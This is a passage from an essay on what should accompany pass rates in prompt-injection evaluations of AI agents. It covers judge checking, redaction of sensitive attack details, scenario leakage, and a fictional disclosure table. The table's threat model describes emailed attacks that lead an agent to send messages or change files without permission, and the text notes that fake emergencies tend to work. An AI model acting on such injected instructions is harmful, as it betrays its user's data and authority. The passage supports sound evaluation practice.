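Much of this information takes little time to report, which matters because developers may object that they don't have time before a release. The tester already knows where the scenarios came from, how many attempts each one got and what went wrong. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences.

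The objection is stronger for checking the judge and running reference models. If a person needs three minutes to label a response, checking 100 responses from each of four models takes 20 hours. Running older models on simple prompts costs little, but running one on a difficult simulated network can cost hundreds of dollars each time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which steps evaluators with small budgets should prioritize. Testers could sensibly start by publishing everything already in their records and stating which checks nobody did.

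A detailed report could also help attackers. Pass rates by band reveal little, but a description of the attack behind the worst result could serve as instructions. McCaslin and colleagues would let developers withhold sensitive details if they show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that outside evaluators state whether any redactions affect their conclusions. Even a summary can point attackers to a weakness, for example by revealing that fake emergencies usually work. In such cases the tester has a good reason to delay publishing the summary until the developer has fixed the problem, but not to leave the failures out of the pass rate.

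Publishing scenarios also lets developers train on them. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing a single example keeps many of the benefits of a private test. A tester could publish one example from each difficulty band and release the results for every scenario under code numbers, without the prompts. Other researchers could then estimate difficulty and, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues, identify which items have degraded and which are still informative. The usual limits of private scenarios would still apply, but an outsider could read the prompts and confirm that they are harmful.

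### What should accompany a pass rate

The entries on the right are what the fictional tester might write. If the test also includes harmless requests, their results need a separate table.

| Disclosure | Entry in the fictional report |
|---|---|
| Threat model | An outsider can email the agent's user but has no access to the company's network. An attack succeeds if the agent sends out a message or changes a file without permission. |
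| Source of the scenarios | Testers adapted 120 from real attacks and invented 80. The 200 scenarios come from 60 stories. |
| How difficulty was set, and by whom | Two testers who don't work for the developer rated every scenario before the test, using a written scale. They agreed on 150 and settled the rest by discussion. |
| Results by band | 78 of 80 easy, 60 of 70 medium and 28 of 50 hard scenarios passed, with intervals that allow for shared stories. |
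| Attempts and attacker resources | One attempt per scenario. The testers spent 40 hours writing attacks and used only public tools. |
| Judge error for each model | People checked 100 of this agent's responses. The judge wrongly flagged 2 of 80 safe ones and missed 1 of 20 unsafe ones. Each reference model has its own figures. |
| Reference models | An older open-weight model passed 74 easy, 41 medium and 12 hard scenarios under the same conditions. |
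| Scenarios that every model passed or failed | All six models tested passed 61 and failed 9, so only 130 scenarios helped to separate them. |
| Departures from the planned setup | A server fault cut the time limit on four hard scenarios. The agent failed three of them, and the results include all four. |
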